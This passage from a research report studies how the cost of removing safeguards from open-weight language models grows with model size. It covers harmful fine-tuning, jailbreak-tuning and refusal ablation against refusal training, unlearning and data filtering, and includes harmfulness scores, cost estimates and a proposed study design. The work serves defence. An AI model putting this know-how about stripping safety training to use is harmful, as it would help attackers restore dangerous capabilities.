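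Model size also has inconsistent effects in unlearning research outside the tampering literature. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) tested methods for removing information about individuals from models that handle both pictures and text. In the Qwen3-VL family, the 8-billion-parameter model kept less of the unwanted information than the 4-billion-parameter one. In another comparison, a 13-billion-parameter model kept more of it than a 7-billion-parameter one on some tests.

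Model families differ even without added defences. A base model only continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some of them. The table shows average scores from StrongREJECT's small grader after malicious attacks. The large grader gave the same overall pattern.

| Family and size | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.65 | 0.55 |
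| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Post-training lowered the scores of every Qwen3 model and raised those of every Llama model. Hossain and colleagues attribute the Llama increase mainly to better answers. The base and post-trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama both refused 10% of requests, but the post-trained one gave slightly more specific and convincing replies. The post-trained Qwen3-4B refused 15% of requests, against 9% for its base model, and its harmful answers were less useful. At 8 billion parameters, post-training changed the score by only 0.03 in either family, so the difference between families may matter little for larger models.

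Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude from TamperTest that tamper resistance appears unrelated to model size. Qwen3 1.7B, for example, scored higher than both the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter versions. But the rank correlation between size and score for their eight undefended models is 0.43. If size and score were unrelated, a correlation at least this high would still occur about one time in seven, so the results are compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. TamperTest also multiplies safety by general ability, which makes any effect of size on the safeguard itself hard to see.

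### How the cost of removal might grow

A simple way to describe how cost depends on size is a power law:

C = C₀ · (N / N₀)ᵏ,

where C is the cost of removing the safeguard from a model with N parameters, and C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ parameters. The exponent k determines how fast the cost grows. For a model ten times as large, the cost rises about 3 times if k is 0.5, 10 times if k is 1 and 100 times if k is 2.

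If an attacker needed the same amount of text at every model size, k would be about 1, because compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. There are two reasons to expect slower growth. Larger models learn more from each example, so they may need fewer steps. They may also better infer missing knowledge from related material that the developer left in.

Small differences in k greatly change the estimated cost of removal. Suppose a developer wants removal to cost at least $10,000 three years from now, and computing gets cheaper by a factor of 1.4 every year. Removal must then cost about $27,000 today. The estimate for a filtered model with 7 billion parameters is about $200. To reach $27,000 from there, k must be about 2.1 for a 70-billion-parameter model, but only about 1.1 for a 700-billion-parameter one.

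Few measurements have been published, and the most useful ones concern medical knowledge in small models. Glarou and Jaggi's token counts give a rough estimate of k if compute per token grows in proportion to model size.

| Defence | Tokens needed at 1,030 million parameters, relative to 113 million | Estimated k |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.8 times | 0.9 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.9 times | 0.9 |
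| Word-by-word filtering | 1.4 times | 1.2 |
| Document filtering plus suppression in pretraining | 5.4 times | 1.8 |

For document filtering and RMU, the compute needed to remove the protection grows slightly more slowly than the model, as the argument about faster learning predicts. For suppression it grows faster than the model, which is the most encouraging result so far for protecting large models. However, at the largest size Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker version of suppression and a stricter version of word-by-word filtering, so these estimates mix the effects of size and settings. For suppression, k is about 1.9 when measured only up to 521 million parameters, and about 1.4 between the two largest models. Extrapolated to 70 billion parameters, those values imply that removal would take either 3,300 or 380 times as much compute as at 1 billion, so neither estimate is reliable enough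 to plan a release around.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports a less hopeful trend for models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In larger models, the fine-tuning needed to undo each defence was a smaller share of pretraining compute, and this share fell faster for RMU than for filtering. The results are compatible with those of Glarou and Jaggi, because both studies gave larger models proportionally more pretraining text. In Glarou and Jaggi's larger models, undoing suppression took more tokens, but the pretraining text grew faster, so those tokens fell from 0.017% of it to 0.010%.

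The two studies disagree about whether RMU or document filtering is harder to undo. At 1.8 billion parameters, *Shaping capabilities* found that filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU. At 1 billion, Glarou and Jaggi found RMU about 1.5 times as resistant as filtering, probably because they applied it to a model whose training data they had already filtered. Comparisons across model sizes can therefore be misleading when the same name covers different defences, as it did for the versions of TAR.

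In both studies, the attacker's target also rises with model size, because each defended model must be brought up to the level of an unfiltered model of the same size, and larger unfiltered models have more medical knowledge. An attacker who needs only a fixed level of dangerous knowledge might find it easier to bring a large filtered model to that level than a small one, even if fully restoring the large model takes more work.

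The starting cost C₀ is also uncertain. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured comes from the model's parameterization, meaning the particular weights that represent its behaviour. Different weights can produce the same answers but respond differently to training, and the paper reports that cheaply changing an unfiltered model's weights gave it similar resistance. If an attacker can also reverse such a change cheaply, $200 may be too high for C₀.

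### A study that could settle the question

No existing study varies defences, model sizes and model families together. A good one would have to treat models that refuse separately from models that lack the knowledge, because most refusal defences can be applied to a trained model, while filtering the training data requires training a new model for every size.

| | Refusal | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|
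| Defences | TAR, SEAM, RepNoise, CRL, Booster, VAA, latent adversarial training and circuit breakers | Document filtering, word-by-word filtering, SGTM, RMU and suppression in pretraining |
| Families and sizes | Llama with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters; Qwen3 with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion | One design with 0.5, 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters |
| Attacks | Full and low-rank harmful fine-tuning, jailbreak-tuning and refusal ablation | Full and low-rank fine-tuning on the missing subject |
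| Budgets | 100, 300 and 1,000 steps | Enough tokens to reach the target, up to a stated limit |
| Main result | Change in harmfulness and refusals relative to the undefended model | Cost to reach a fixed level, and cost to match an unfiltered model of the same size |

Eight refusal defences are enough for a meaningful rank correlation, since two unrelated rankings of eight would reach 0.64 only about one time in twenty. The researchers should retune each defence at each model size, because settings chosen on a small model may not suit a large one. They should also replace any defence that ruins general ability before calculating the correlation.

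The refusal study has 54 models, including the undefended originals. Running each of the three fine-tuning attacks 20 times on every model at each of the three budgets would take 9,720 runs. If a run costs $6 for an 8-billion-parameter model and the cost is proportional to model size, the attacks would cost about $150,000. About 85% of that would be spent on the 32- and 70-billion-parameter models. Training the defences would cost extra.

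Two rankings will differ by chance alone, so the researchers also need to know how much a ranking changes when they rerun the attacks on the same models. Rerunning all the attacks on the 8-billion-parameter models with new seeds would add about $19,000 to the cost. If the original and repeated rankings at that size have a correlation of 0.7, a correlation of 0.7 between the 8-billion and 70-billion rankings would not be evidence that size changes the order.

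The knowledge study would be harder to fund. If the amount of pretraining text grows in proportion to the model, a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 49 times as much pretraining compute as a 1-billion-parameter one. At the largest size, the researchers could pretrain only the undefended model and versions with the two or three defences that did best on smaller models. At the smaller sizes, they should pretrain each model with more than one seed, since Glarou and Jaggi used only one and couldn't tell how much their results depend on it.

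The maintainers could rank defences on 8-billion-parameter models and test only the leaders on larger ones if the 8-billion rankings matched those at 32 and 70 billion about as closely as repeated 8-billion rankings matched each other. If rankings were similar across sizes within each model family but differed between families, the maintainers would need a separate table for each family. If rankings changed with size even within a family, developers would have to run the attack suite on the model they intend to release.
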